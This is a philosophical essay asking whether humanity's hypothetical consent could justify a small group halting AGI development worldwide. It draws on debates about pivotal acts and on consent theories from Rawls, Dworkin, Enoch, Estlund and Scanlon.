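# Whether humanity's hypothetical agreement to halting AGI can be specified

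## The claim that humanity would have agreed to a halt

Hypothetical consent is consent that a person did not give but would have given under stated conditions. A surgeon relies on it when operating on an unconscious stranger, and political philosophers use a related idea to ask whether people have reason to accept the laws and institutions they live under. Suppose that a company, a government or a small group of people stopped the whole world from building artificial general intelligence without asking anyone. They might defend this by saying that humanity would have agreed. That defence works only if hypothetical consent can justify such an act, and only if there is a fact about what humanity would have agreed to despite people's deep disagreement about the danger.

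### AGI, superintelligence and a decisive halt

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, instead defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the Taipei Times (2025) noted that technology leaders give a wide assortment of other definitions. A system could outperform people at most paid work and still fall short at much other cognitive work, so a halt based on OpenAI's definition would forbid some systems that a halt based on the first definition would allow.

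Recent proposals for a halt mostly target superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. A halt on AGI would also rule out superintelligence, but a halt on superintelligence would still allow AGI. A person could sensibly want AGI for medical research while dreading superintelligence.

A decisive halt is an action, by one actor or a small group, that stops everyone from building AGI for a long time. A laboratory pausing its own research is not a decisive halt, because its competitors can continue.

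### Pivotal acts and negotiated halts

Writers on AI safety have mostly discussed decisive halts under an older name, the "pivotal act". *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the term to a 2015 article on Arbital, a website of explanatory essays. The article reserved it for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who defined the term, wanted readers not to stretch it, since people would be tempted to apply it to any project that helped a little.

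A pivotal act, by that definition, need not stop anybody. One of the article's examples is an AI that copies human researchers into computers, where they could spend decades or centuries on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. A halt is also not necessarily a pivotal act. The LessWrong post objects to using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, and a reply to the post adds that a delay is pivotal only when combined with some way of turning the extra time into a good long-term outcome. Agreeing to a halt is therefore different from agreeing to a pivotal act, which succeeds by definition, because a halt may not lead to a good outcome.

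In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky considers such an act, rather than relying on persuading people to stop, because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He also holds that preventing every other AGI takes a great deal of power, and that nothing with that much power is "passively safe in virtue of its weakness" (quoted by the AI researcher Andrew Critch in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, 2022). If Yudkowsky is right, the tool that brings about the halt is itself dangerous, and people who would welcome a world without AGI might still reject this way of achieving it.

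A negotiated halt pursues the same end by treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty with global enforcement, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the assumption that a pause runs against a state's self-interest. *Against Coercion* (2026) casts more doubt on a freeze, arguing that it is the safest option in theory, but only if it is permanent and universal, and that efforts to slow development have so far failed.

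Governments agree to a negotiated halt. This distinguishes it from a decisive halt, though not completely, because governments sign on behalf of citizens who object, and global enforcement could reach countries that never signed. Still, a treaty records who agreed, whereas a decisive halt would leave no record of agreement from anyone outside the group that acted.

### Why consent comes up

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has by Häggström's account asked few or none of the world's eight billion people whether he may risk their lives by releasing ever more capable AI.

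Häggström is writing about permission to build AGI, but someone who imposed a halt would not have asked permission either. A halt would affect developers in one country and patients in another who hope that AI will find a cure. Even if it were later lifted, it could be irreversible for many of them, because some patients may die in the meantime. Whoever imposed the halt could fairly reply that inaction also imposes on everyone whatever risk the developers are running. But while this shows that neither course has people's consent, it doesn't show that they would have chosen the halt.

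Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, raises a difficulty with asking everyone for permission. Informed consent in medicine gives each person a veto. If everyone had a veto over projects that affect millions, nearly all of those projects would stop, along with the technical progress that has made people richer. Under any weaker rule, some people would bear the consequences without having consented. In the case of AGI, a single objector could stop development if building AGI required everyone's consent, but could also prevent a halt if halting required it. Individual consent therefore cannot settle the matter until somebody decides which of the two courses needs permission.

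Häggström's own remedy is elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters know the subject. He adds that we have neither at present. A group that believed catastrophe was months away could not wait for such elections, and no forum exists for putting the question to the whole world.

### Whether a small group may act

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, defends action by a few. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to steer the arrival of AGI, but since there is none, he argues that the task of preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it. In his view, a small group may stop the world from destroying itself, but must then hand the larger choices about the future to a process that leaves room for moral growth, without locking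 in anyone's present values, including the group's own. He says it would have been a tragedy to lock in the morals of the Romans. Soares justifies the halt by necessity and does not claim that humanity would have agreed to it. He appeals to hypothetical agreement when he discusses the larger choices, saying that most people would prefer to leave space for moral growth and guessing that what he would want after ideal reflection differs little, if at all, from what humanity would want.

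Critch objects to making such plans at all. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he grants that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably do so. But he denies that the first developer should therefore shut the others down by force. He argues that long before it had AGI, the company would have surprising capabilities it could demonstrate to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate. He also argues that merely intending to use force makes other institutions distrust the company, its own staff suspect one another, and rivals who fear an attack race harder and take more risks. Critch does think humanity should have a means of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but not one controlled by AGI developers. In a follow-up, he explains that he objects to getting the whole "pivot"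 from a single "act", not to the pivot itself.

Much of this dispute is about time. One commenter on Critch's post asked what good it does to call this the UN's job if nobody can get the UN to care. Under Soares's post, Rob Bensinger, who helped edit it, argued that the gap between AI matching the best human scientists and AI far surpassing them might be one year, perhaps five, while most hopes for governance seem to need something like fifty. Another commenter replied with examples from arms control. Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1968 and states signed it in 1972, while the New START treaty on nuclear weapons took about two years. But the same commenter dates the ideas behind nuclear deterrence to around 1960, twelve years before the 1972 agreement built on them. Five years may be enough to negotiate a treaty that governments already see the case for, but it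 is much less clear that five years is enough to persuade them as well.

Soares and Yudkowsky have since focused their public efforts on persuasion. The magazine Arc describes their 2025 book as aiming to build a coalition to stop frontier AI now. A coalition needs people's actual agreement, so the appeal to what people would have agreed to matters most if that effort fails or comes too late.

### Four kinds of consent

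People give actual consent by saying yes when asked, either individually or through a vote. Tacit consent is inferred from conduct, such as staying in a country or using a product, so it can hardly cover a halt that nobody has announced. Retrospective consent is approval given afterwards, which is too late to guide the actor and may have been shaped by the halt itself. Someone who must decide beforehand and cannot ask can therefore appeal only to hypothetical consent.

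The claim that humanity would have agreed to a halt has two versions. The first is that real people, as they are, would have said yes if asked. The second is that improved versions of them, better informed or more impartial, would have said yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* calls the second version "doubly counterfactual", since both the asking and the people are imaginary, and reports that most contemporary theorists use it. Replacing real people with better reasoners in this way is called idealization. An actor who says "they would have agreed" may mean either version, but a good opinion poll could directly refute only the first.

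No published work appears to apply hypothetical consent to an AGI halt. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) comes close, using explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent as benchmarks for the governance of AI, but not for a decision to stop building it. *Against Coercion* considers a freeze in social contract terms, but the contract it recommends is between humans and AIs. Any argument for a halt based on hypothetical consent therefore extends theories that philosophers developed mainly to judge constitutions and moral principles.

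### The original position and the general model

The best known of these theories is that of John Rawls, the philosopher who revived the social contract in the twentieth century. In his original position, imagined parties choose the principles of justice for their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they are in that society. Someone who may turn out to be rich or poor, devout or secular, has no reason to favour one group. Because the parties are equally rational and lack the knowledge that sets people at odds, the same arguments convince each of them, so any one party's choice represents everyone's.

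Rawls's device is one case of a general model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In this model, parties (N) choose a rule (R) in a setting (M). Their choice gives real people (N*) a reason to endorse and comply with R, insofar as the real people can share the parties' reasons for choosing it. All four terms can be filled in for an AGI halt.

| | In Rawls's theory | For an AGI halt |
|---|---|---|
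| N, the parties | Representatives who reason alike and want goods that are useful whatever one's aims | Stand-ins for everyone the halt would bind, with stated values and stated beliefs about AI risk |
| M, the setting | The original position, behind the veil | A choice, made before the act, between permitting a halt and letting development go on |
| R, the rule | Principles of justice for a society's main institutions | A rule that permits a small group to stop everyone from building AGI in stated circumstances |
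| N*, the real people | The citizens of that society | Everyone alive, AI developers and sceptics included, and perhaps later generations |

A halt is a single act, but the parties to a hypothetical agreement choose a general rule, so that rule must be specified carefully. One possible rule is that a small group may stop everyone from building AGI when the risk of extinction is high and no collective decision can come in time. Parties who accept this rule permit any group that meets the conditions to act, not just one wise group, so they must account for groups that wrongly believe they meet them.

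The parties must also have beliefs about the baseline, which is what happens if they refuse the rule, and about life under it. Without these, according to the encyclopedia, their choice has no definite result. For a halt, the baseline is continued AI development, and people disagree about what that would bring. Rawls's veil does little to resolve this, because it hides whether a party is a chip engineer or a farmer but doesn't supply the probability that AI will kill them both. If the theorist gives her a high probability, she may well choose the halt, but a real person who thinks the risk is near zero cannot easily share her reason.

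The claim that humanity would have agreed thus raises three questions:

1. **Does hypothetical agreement have moral force?** The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that it cannot bind anyone, and a defender of the halt must either answer him or show that the agreement does some work other than binding. T. M. Scanlon's theory, which asks what no one could reasonably reject, offers one such route.
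2. **Is its content determinate?** That is, does it have one definite answer once the conditions are stated? The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that parties who resemble real people will agree only on a range of acceptable arrangements, each better than none, and will rank them differently. In the case of AGI they might all prefer some halt to no halt and still divide over whether it should last five years or fifty.
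3. **Could the actor know it?** An answer might exist and be out of reach. The people most likely to impose a halt are those already convinced of the danger, who may too readily suppose that anyone well informed would side with them, and they could hardly test that belief by asking the world about their plan without giving it away.

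## Whether an agreement never made can justify anything

Suppose a small group has halted AGI development everywhere, and three people complain. The first is a developer who had told the group she refused. The second is a citizen whom nobody asked. The third supports the halt and would have said yes, but resents that the group went ahead without asking her. The group tells each of them, "You would have agreed," and for the developer it adds, "if you had understood the danger."

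Philosophers disagree about how much such an answer can justify. They developed their views by thinking about contracts, hospitals and governments, so those views have to be extended to cover the three people.

### Hypothetical contracts

The best-known objection comes from Dworkin's *The Original Position*, a 1973 critique of Rawls. He points out that a man's signature on an actual contract is in itself a strong reason to hold him to it, even if he misjudged his own interests when he signed. A hypothetical contract supplies no such reason, and Dworkin denies that it is even a weak version of a real one: "it is no contract at all".

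Dworkin illustrates this with a game of poker. In the middle of a hand, the players find that the deck is one card short. One of them proposes throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. The first player might say that the other would certainly have agreed if they had discussed short decks before the game. Dworkin thinks this adds nothing to the first player's real argument, which is that throwing in the hand is so obviously fair that only someone about to win could object. If the other player can answer that argument, he doesn't also have to answer the claim that he would have agreed. It also matters why he would have agreed. If he would have given in because he was desperate to play, he can admit that and add that he is lucky nobody raised the subject.

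If the developer refuses because her company is ahead, she resembles the player with the winning hand. Before any company was ahead, she might have agreed that everyone should stop if the technology proved dangerous. By Dworkin's reasoning, the group cannot hold her to an agreement she never made. It has to argue that stopping is fair and sensible, which is harder than in poker, where both players can count the cards. She may refuse because she thinks the risk is low, and telling her what she would have agreed to doesn't show that she is wrong. A small country's government might have joined a halt only because larger countries insisted. If told that it would have agreed, it could reply that it was lucky they never insisted.

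It also matters when someone would have agreed. In another of Dworkin's examples, a man who doesn't know his painting is valuable would sell it for $100 on Monday, but learns its value on Tuesday. A court could not fairly force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday. Similarly, it may make sense to sell a betting ticket on a longshot for twice its cost before the race, but that does not make it fair for someone to take it for that sum when the horse is about to win.

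These cases rely on a distinction between antecedent and actual interest. A bet is in a person's antecedent interest if it has the best odds given what she knows at the time, even if the horse then loses, and in her actual interest if the horse wins, even if the bet was silly. Her antecedent interest can change as she learns more, so Dworkin concludes that the fact that a choice suited her under great uncertainty is not a good argument for enforcing it on her once she knows much more. He thinks Rawls's argument has this flaw. The parties choose cautious principles because the veil hides their talents from them, but real people know their talents, and some would do better under other principles.

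The citizen could find himself in the same situation. While he is healthy, he may have an antecedent interest in a halt, because the chance that he will need a cure that only AGI could find seems small next to the chance that AGI kills everyone. Five years into the halt, he falls ill. The halt may now be against his interest, and the fact that he would once have accepted it doesn't make it fair to keep enforcing it on him. The group would have a much better reply if he had actually agreed to the halt while healthy.

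Dworkin allows an exception. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think the man would consent to a transfusion if awake. This helps to justify the transfusion even if the man later condemns it, perhaps after a religious conversion. His will favoured the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor acted. He lost nothing by not being consulted, because he would have consented.

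The citizen might fall under this exception if he would have said yes on the day. But a decisive halt, unlike a transfusion, lasts for years, and people change their minds in that time. The political philosopher David Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, sees no reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification that he accepted at college. He argues that a lasting policy must have a justification that would survive reasonable changes in people's views. The exception also fits the supporter badly, because she thinks she has lost something even though, like the patient, she would have consented.

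### Having a reason and being forced

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls this objection the "standard indictment" and argues that it doesn't apply to a whole class of theories, those that use hypothetical agreement to justify moral principles such as the duty not to harm people. Hardly anyone thinks this duty binds only those who have agreed to it, so a philosopher who derives it from what people would agree to doesn't need that agreement to bind them as a signature would. The agreement is meant to show that people have a reason to follow the principle of their own accord. Stark puts Scanlon's theory in this class.

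She also denies that the argument would work just as well without the imagined agreement. In theories like Rawls's, as she reads them, what makes principles just is that the parties would choose them. People who disagree deeply about morality cannot justify principles to one another from any single moral outlook, so the theorist needs a different standard, which the choice of suitably described parties provides.

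Stark argues, however, that only actual consent can license coercion. If a woman promises a man $25 to weed her garden and doesn't pay after he does the work, he has a right to get the money from her. If he weeds it unasked, he has no such right, even if she would have agreed to pay $25. Stark faults the philosopher Thomas Nagel for treating a test for enforced conformity as a natural extension of Scanlon's test for unforced agreement.

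This leads her to separate legitimacy from obligation. A political principle or institution is legitimate if it has a sound justification, which hypothetical agreement can supply. Obligation concerns whether particular people must obey it. An American can regard Canada's government as legitimate without having to obey most of its laws. Obligation needs a separate source, such as Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions. Stark holds that a state may coerce people only if they are obligated to obey.

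A rule against building AGI while it might kill everyone could well pass a test of hypothetical agreement. A developer would then have a reason to stop, whatever she had said. But a decisive halt doesn't leave that choice to her, so the group imposing it must also show that she has an obligation to stop and that a small group may enforce it. The most obvious basis for that obligation is the duty not to put other people's lives at serious risk. Bystanders may take a drunk driver's keys without considering whether he would have consented when sober, and the case for stopping developers looks similar if they really are endangering everyone. In that case, though, the danger to others justifies the halt, whether or not the developer would have agreed to it.

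Nobody, however, is ordering the citizen or the supporter to do anything, though they do lose whatever AGI would have brought them. Stark's rule about coercion therefore protects them less. It would still be misleading to tell them that the halt was almost voluntary because they had every reason to accept it. Stark criticises Rawls and Nagel for such remarks, since a patient who has surgery against her will does not have it voluntarily, however good her reasons for having it.

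### Whether consent does any work

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, turns the complaint that hypothetical consent adds nothing into a precise argument. Take an unconscious patient who would have consented to a transfusion because she wants to live and cares about her family and her projects. Those seem to be reasons enough for the doctor to treat her. Enoch calls this the Transitivity Argument, and for an act that consent would permit it runs as follows:

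1. The act is permissible in virtue of the consent that the person would have given.
2. She would have given it in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. The act is therefore permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Hypothetical consent therefore does no work in justifying the act.

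The argument looks strong when applied to halting AGI. If the group may halt AGI because humanity would have consented, and humanity would have consented because AGI threatened to kill everyone, then the threat itself would justify the halt, and the group would not need to mention consent. If AGI posed no such threat, the claim that humanity would have consented loses its basis.

Enoch states the problem more precisely using a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Consent can matter because it engages a person's will, or because it shows that she has the right kind of reasons. If it matters because it engages her will, hypothetical consent seems useless, since she never exercised her will. But if it matters because of her reasons, those reasons seem to provide all the justification without it. Stark also quotes Waldron's point that moving from what people accept to what they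 would accept shifts the emphasis from their will to their reasons.

Enoch grants the first four steps for the sake of argument but denies that the fifth follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process depends only on whether the substance dissolves, then its solubility explains the process better than its particular structure does. Philosophers call a property like solubility "multiply realizable", and hypothetical consent may be such a property. The patient might have consented from fear of death, from blind obedience to doctors, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed whenever she would have consented, for whatever reason, then her hypothetical consent itself helps justify proceeding.

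People might also support a halt for many reasons, including fear of extinction, fear for their jobs and religious objections to building artificial minds. If the group may act whenever people would agree, whatever their reasons, then their agreement matters in a way that no single reason does. But Enoch says his answer works well for hypothetical conditions such as "if she had been conscious" or "if he had been well informed", and less well for "if he had been rational", because asking what a rational person would agree to comes close to asking what there is good reason to do.

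Well-informed people disagree about the danger from AGI, so the condition "if people had understood the danger from AGI" doesn't settle what they would have agreed to. The group can get a clear answer only by imagining people who share its own estimate of the danger, and then its justification rests on that estimate rather than on the agreement.

### Deep commitments and the final say

Blocking the Transitivity Argument only leaves open the possibility that hypothetical consent matters, and Enoch still has to show when it does. His test is to ask why we value actual consent and whether hypothetical consent serves the same purpose. Hypothetical water would fail a test like this because it can't quench thirst, which is why a thirsty person wants water.

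Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would benefit equally from a transfusion, neither of whom has consented to it. One would have welcomed it, while the other is a Christian Scientist who would have refused it on religious grounds. He is sure there is a moral difference between treating the one and treating the other, even if treating both is permissible.

The Christian Scientist's hypothetical refusal does not fully explain the difference, because a patient with a fear of needles would have refused too, and Enoch thinks the doctor may go ahead once this patient is unconscious. The two refusals differ in depth. The anxious patient may see his fear as something that happens to him and wish he were rid of it, while the Christian Scientist identifies with her belief and wants to act on it. Giving her the transfusion is therefore an assault on who she is. Enoch calls the value involved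 nonalienation, which means being treated in line with one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this value, because a doctor can respect an unconscious patient's commitments by asking what she would have agreed to.

Autonomy also includes what Enoch calls sovereignty, which is having the final say over a matter that is one's own to decide. He imagines asking for the salt at dinner while his daughter, who worries about his health, refuses to pass it. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but he has insisted, and the decision is his because it concerns his body. Hypothetical consent cannot satisfy sovereignty, because once he has made a decision that belongs to him, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant.

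Consent to sex is mainly about sovereignty, so a refusal stands even if the person would have agreed under better conditions. Enoch thinks politics is similar. He finds it "entirely ludicrous" for one side in a deadlocked political disagreement to coerce the other on the ground that the other's deeper commitments support its policy. A dictatorship that governs in line with everyone's deep commitments is still a dictatorship, because the people have no say. He concludes that accounts of political authority based on hypothetical consent are "hopeless".

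This conclusion applies directly to a small group that imposed a halt, because it would be settling a worldwide disagreement by force. It most weakens the group's answer to the developer. If building AGI is her life's work, the halt goes against both her deep commitments and her stated decision. But if she cares most about keeping people safe and builds AGI only because her rivals do, a halt might suit her commitments better than her own conduct does. Enoch discusses a composer who insists that an apparent mistake in her score is not one. We may have reason to correct the score, and may even do so out of respect for her deep commitments, but we cannot claim to be respecting her sovereignty. Likewise, the group could at most tell the developer that it had reason to stop her and did so out of respect for her deep commitments.

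The citizen may have no opinion about AGI and still be deeply committed to his children's survival. A halt that protected them would fit that commitment, but it can protect them only if AGI threatens them.

The supporter's complaint is only about sovereignty. She is like the colleague in an example by Japa Pallikkathayil, which Enoch mentions in a footnote. The colleague would gladly lend you a book but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Enoch suggests that in such cases we may need to ask what an ideal adviser would recommend for the person as she actually is. An adviser who knew how much the supporter minds being left out might still recommend the halt if it would save her life. But the adviser would be judging a halt imposed without asking her, so a group that knows only that she favours a halt doesn't know what the adviser would recommend.

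### Whether a refusal can be void

Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, offers a reason to disregard the developer's refusal. Most people accept that consent given under duress is void. Many would add that consent to becoming a slave is void even if the person truly wants it, so consent can also be void for moral reasons. Estlund asks why a refusal should never be void too.

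Estlund gives the example of a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a plane crash and tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. It would be wrong for Joe to refuse. If her authority depended on his consent, he could escape it by wrongly refusing: "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Because the refusal is wrong, Estlund treats it as void, which leaves Joe under her authority as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent.

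Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require an action by commanding it. Small mistakes in a command do not remove this authority. If the attendant sends Joe for bandages and Joe rightly thinks that fresh water should come first, he must still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high. Estlund also argues that if a refusal would have made no difference, a person does not escape authority just because no one gave her the chance to refuse.

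This seems to help the group, because if it would be wrong for the developer to refuse to stop, her refusal is void, and the citizen is in the same position as if the group had asked him. But the importance of a task is not enough to make refusing wrong. Estlund points out that I cannot command you to help me build a temple to my god, even if my religion is true and the temple would be of great value. Someone organising the rescue of a drowning person, however, can command your help. People who expect AGI to cause extinction see a halt as a rescue, but a developer who thinks the risk is tiny may see it as a project based on beliefs she does not share, like the temple.

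Some wrongful refusals keep their force. If a friend won't lend you his car to go to a film, you may not take it, even if he has lately borrowed yours several times and is wrong to refuse. The same holds when a partner wrongly refuses sex. By contrast, a roommate who never lets you play the stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund admits that he doesn't know what criterion separates these cases. But he notes that voiding the refusal in the car and sex cases would let someone interfere with another person's property or body, whereas voiding a refusal of authority only creates a duty to obey. Voiding that refusal doesn't permit anyone to do anything, not even to issue the orders.

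Normative consent could therefore oblige the developer to stop when the group told her to, but it could not by itself permit the group to destroy her chips. If the group acted in secret, it would have given her no order to obey.

Some critics question whether normative consent adds anything, objecting that the reasons a person ought to consent are what justify the duty to obey. Enoch names Gopal Sreenivasan as one of them, for his 2009 article "Oh, But You Should Have". Joe ought to agree because injured people need organised help, and that already seems a good enough reason for him to obey. Enoch thinks normative consent is especially vulnerable to this objection because its hypothetical condition, that the person chooses as morality requires, is itself moral. Estlund (2009) replied to Sreenivasan in the same issue of the journal.

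Estlund had already argued in his 2005 paper that whether it would be wrong to refuse new authority is a different question from whether that authority already exists. The injuries make it wrong for Joe to refuse, and because refusing would be wrong, he is under the attendant's authority. Estlund denies it follows that the injuries are enough to establish her authority directly. The case of the bandages gives him some support, because the needs of the injured don't easily explain why Joe should follow a mistaken order, while a duty to accept that the attendant is in charge might.

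So normative consent matters most to a group that wants to be obeyed even when it is somewhat wrong. In *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, Maring (2017) describes a leader who seizes control in a crisis and begins giving orders. The others ought to do as she says because her orders are right. But Maring argues that normative consent fails, as do all other theories on which she gains genuine authority without the others doing anything to give it to her. If Maring is correct, the developer should stop if stopping is right, but owes the group no obedience if the group has misjudged the danger.

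Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, likewise argues that theories of this kind lack too many of ordinary consent's virtues to justify political obligation. Hall argues in a dissertation that even if normative consent worked, it would bind people to procedures likely to reach correct answers (epistemic procedures) rather than to democratic ones. Experts might welcome that result, but any group that imposed a halt would presumably believe it was the expert one. In his 2011 reply, Estlund concedes that he has offered little positive argument for several central parts of his wider theory, and defends them as provisional steps worth investigating.

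### The bridge and the salt

Another of Enoch's cases is much more favorable to the group. A walker is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. Someone who knows this shares no language with the walker and cannot wait for an interpreter, so he holds the walker back. The walker objects, but he would have changed his plans if he had known that the bridge was unstable. Enoch thinks that this may make the restraint permissible.

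A halt could resemble this case in that the danger may be fatal, there may be no time to persuade anyone, and almost nobody wants to die. But the walker doesn't know what his rescuer knows, whereas the developer has heard the warnings in her own language, has examined the danger herself and thinks it is safe to proceed. Enoch took the example loosely from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which allowed the restraint if the bridge was known to be unsafe. If there was only a risk, Mill thought others should warn the walker and then let him decide.

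Mill's walker risks only his own life, but the developer is more like Häggström's imagined taxi driver, who has passengers in the car. Her refusal therefore carries less weight than Enoch's refusal in the salt example, because he may decide how much salt he eats, while she may not decide alone whether to expose everyone alive to a risk of death. For the same reason, the group cannot claim the final say. If the risk falls on everyone, the decision belongs to everyone, and a group that imposes a long halt takes that decision away from them, as does a developer who presses on.

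Enoch and Estlund seem to differ on how much a refusal matters in politics. Enoch likens political coercion to sex, where a refusal settles the matter. Estlund agrees that any basically sane person can forbid sex for any reason, but he doubts that state coercion works the same way, though he doesn't rule it out. Even if Estlund is right, this gives the group only limited support, because a state that coerces people may be backed by elections and courts, and the group has neither.

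A halt might start like the bridge case and become more like the salt case. The rescuer lets go once the interpreter arrives, and a doctor must ask the patient about further treatment once she wakes up. If AGI were only weeks away, the group could plausibly say that it had no time to ask anyone. It could hardly say so years later, when people could give an actual answer and sovereignty would require the group to respect it. Hypothetical consent therefore gives much better support to a halt that lasts just long enough to ask people than to a decisive halt.

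### Permission, a lesser wrong, or evidence

Hypothetical consent might permit the group to impose a short halt on people who would have agreed but whom it could not ask, and the citizen could be one of them. But a doctor can treat a patient who would have agreed and leave the Christian Scientist alone, whereas nobody can halt AGI for the citizen without also halting it for the developer. The citizen's consent, actual or hypothetical, can waive only his own complaint. If the group's permission rested on consent alone, the developer would have the kind of veto that worried Häggström. Scanlon's theory avoids this problem by comparing people's objections instead of requiring their consent.

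Hypothetical consent may make an act less wrong even when it doesn't make the act permissible. Enoch points out that someone who thinks boxing is wrong can still think that punching a willing opponent is less wrong than punching an unwilling one, and he suggests that hypothetical consent could have a similar effect. Dougherty likewise argues that actual consent can make a wrongful act less serious without making it permissible. In the same way, the group wronged the supporter by denying her a say, but it would have wronged her more if it had also forced on her a future she rejects. Hypothetical consent does little to reduce the wrong to the developer unless the halt fits what she cares about most.

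Hypothetical consent can also be evidence of reasons that do not depend on it. Enoch compares this to asking what Jesus would do. People who ask this may take the answer only as a sign of what is right, without thinking that Jesus's doing something makes it right. Such evidence is useful when it is easier to tell what people would agree to than to weigh the reasons directly.

The group cannot use an imagined agreement to find out how dangerous AGI is, because what well-informed people would agree to depends partly on how dangerous it is. The group could learn more from it about how much risk people would bear for a given benefit, because people's own attitudes are the evidence for that. Even then, it would be guessing at other people's wishes, as relatives do when a patient cannot speak.

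## Whether anyone could reasonably reject a halt

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon counts an act as wrong if it would break any set of rules for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject as the basis of an informed, unforced agreement. This test depends on what people could reasonably reject, so it doesn't require anyone to have actually agreed to anything. Gratuitous torture is wrong even if nobody objects, because the victim has grounds for objecting. Similarly, a forecast of how most of humanity would vote on a halt wouldn't determine whether the halt is permissible. That depends on how strong each person's reasons for objecting to it are, compared with other people's reasons for objecting to the alternatives.

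This is how Scanlon avoids Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract binds no one. A group that relied on his theory would tell an unwilling developer that her reasons for carrying on are weaker than other people's reasons for wanting her to stop, rather than hold her to a bargain she never made. She could reply with better reasons if she had them. Scanlon also does without Rawls's veil. In his theory, people know who they are, and they consider others because they want to be able to justify themselves to them.

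Philosophers have mostly applied this test to rescues, road traffic and vaccines, so whether an AGI halt passes it still has to be worked out.

### Which objections count

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, describes two constraints on reasonable rejection. Under the individualist restriction, people may object only on their own behalf, so they cannot add their complaints together. Under the greater burden principle, it is unreasonable to reject a rule for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Under these constraints, killing one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort is wrong, because none of the ten million has a complaint as strong as his.

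Scanlon considers the standpoints people occupy, such as that of a patient or a driver, rather than named individuals. He uses the term "generic reasons" for the reasons anyone in a given position would have. Suikkanen (2019) reports in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that Scanlon's examples include bodily injury, being unable to rely on other people's assurances, and lacking control over one's own body. A developer can therefore object that a halt would end the work she has built her life around, since anyone in her position would mind that. She can't add that she promised her late father she would build AGI. Enoch's nonalienation, by contrast, depends on what the particular person cares about most deeply.

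People can object to a rule for reasons other than well-being. Someone can reject a rule that assigns burdens by race because it treats her race as relevant, even if it leaves her no worse off than a lottery would. Endörfer describes someone who aims a six-chambered gun loaded with five rounds at strangers' legs, pulls the trigger once and fully compensates anyone he hits. People could still reject a rule that allowed this. AGI developers and a group that imposed a halt would both be doing something to people without asking them, so either might face this kind of objection even if nobody ended up worse off.

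Critics say that the test is redundant. If people can reject a rule because it permits wrong acts, we must already know which acts are wrong to use the test. Contractualists reply that "because it is wrong" is not an admissible objection. A person has to say what the rule does to her, and comparing such complaints determines which acts are wrong. The developer therefore can't just call the halt unjust. She has to say that outsiders would end her work by force based on their own estimate of the danger. Likewise, someone who fears AGI has to say that it may kill her, not just that building it is reckless. The reply seems to show that the test is not empty, though how much weight each complaint gets is still largely a matter of judgement.

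### Three rules

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has applied contractualism to the choice among charitable causes, starts by listing candidate principles and then asks whether anyone could reasonably reject them. For an AGI halt, three candidates cover most of the ground:

- **Anyone May Halt:** anyone able to halt AGI development may do so.
- **Authorized Halts Only:** no one may halt it without authorization from some body entitled to give it.
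- **Building May Continue:** developers may go on despite a risk of extinction.

The strongest objections come from people in quite different positions.

| Who objects | To Anyone May Halt | To Authorized Halts Only | To Building May Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Someone else's guess about the danger ends her work by force | An official body could still end her work, though she could argue her case first | She may die too, and rivals may leave her little choice about the pace |
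| A dying patient who hopes for a cure | She may lose her last chance of living | She may lose the same chance, after a hearing | Very little, since an early death costs her only the time she has left |
| A young person | A mistaken halt could do damage that she would live with for decades | If authorization comes too late, she may lose most of her life | She may lose most of her life |
| Someone who expects no benefit from AGI | She is exposed to whatever force the halt requires | She bears the risk while others deliberate | She bears a risk of death and gets nothing for it |
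| Someone subject to the halting group's new power | She can neither remove the group nor correct it | The authorized body might abuse the same power | Developers who succeed might gain as much power over her |

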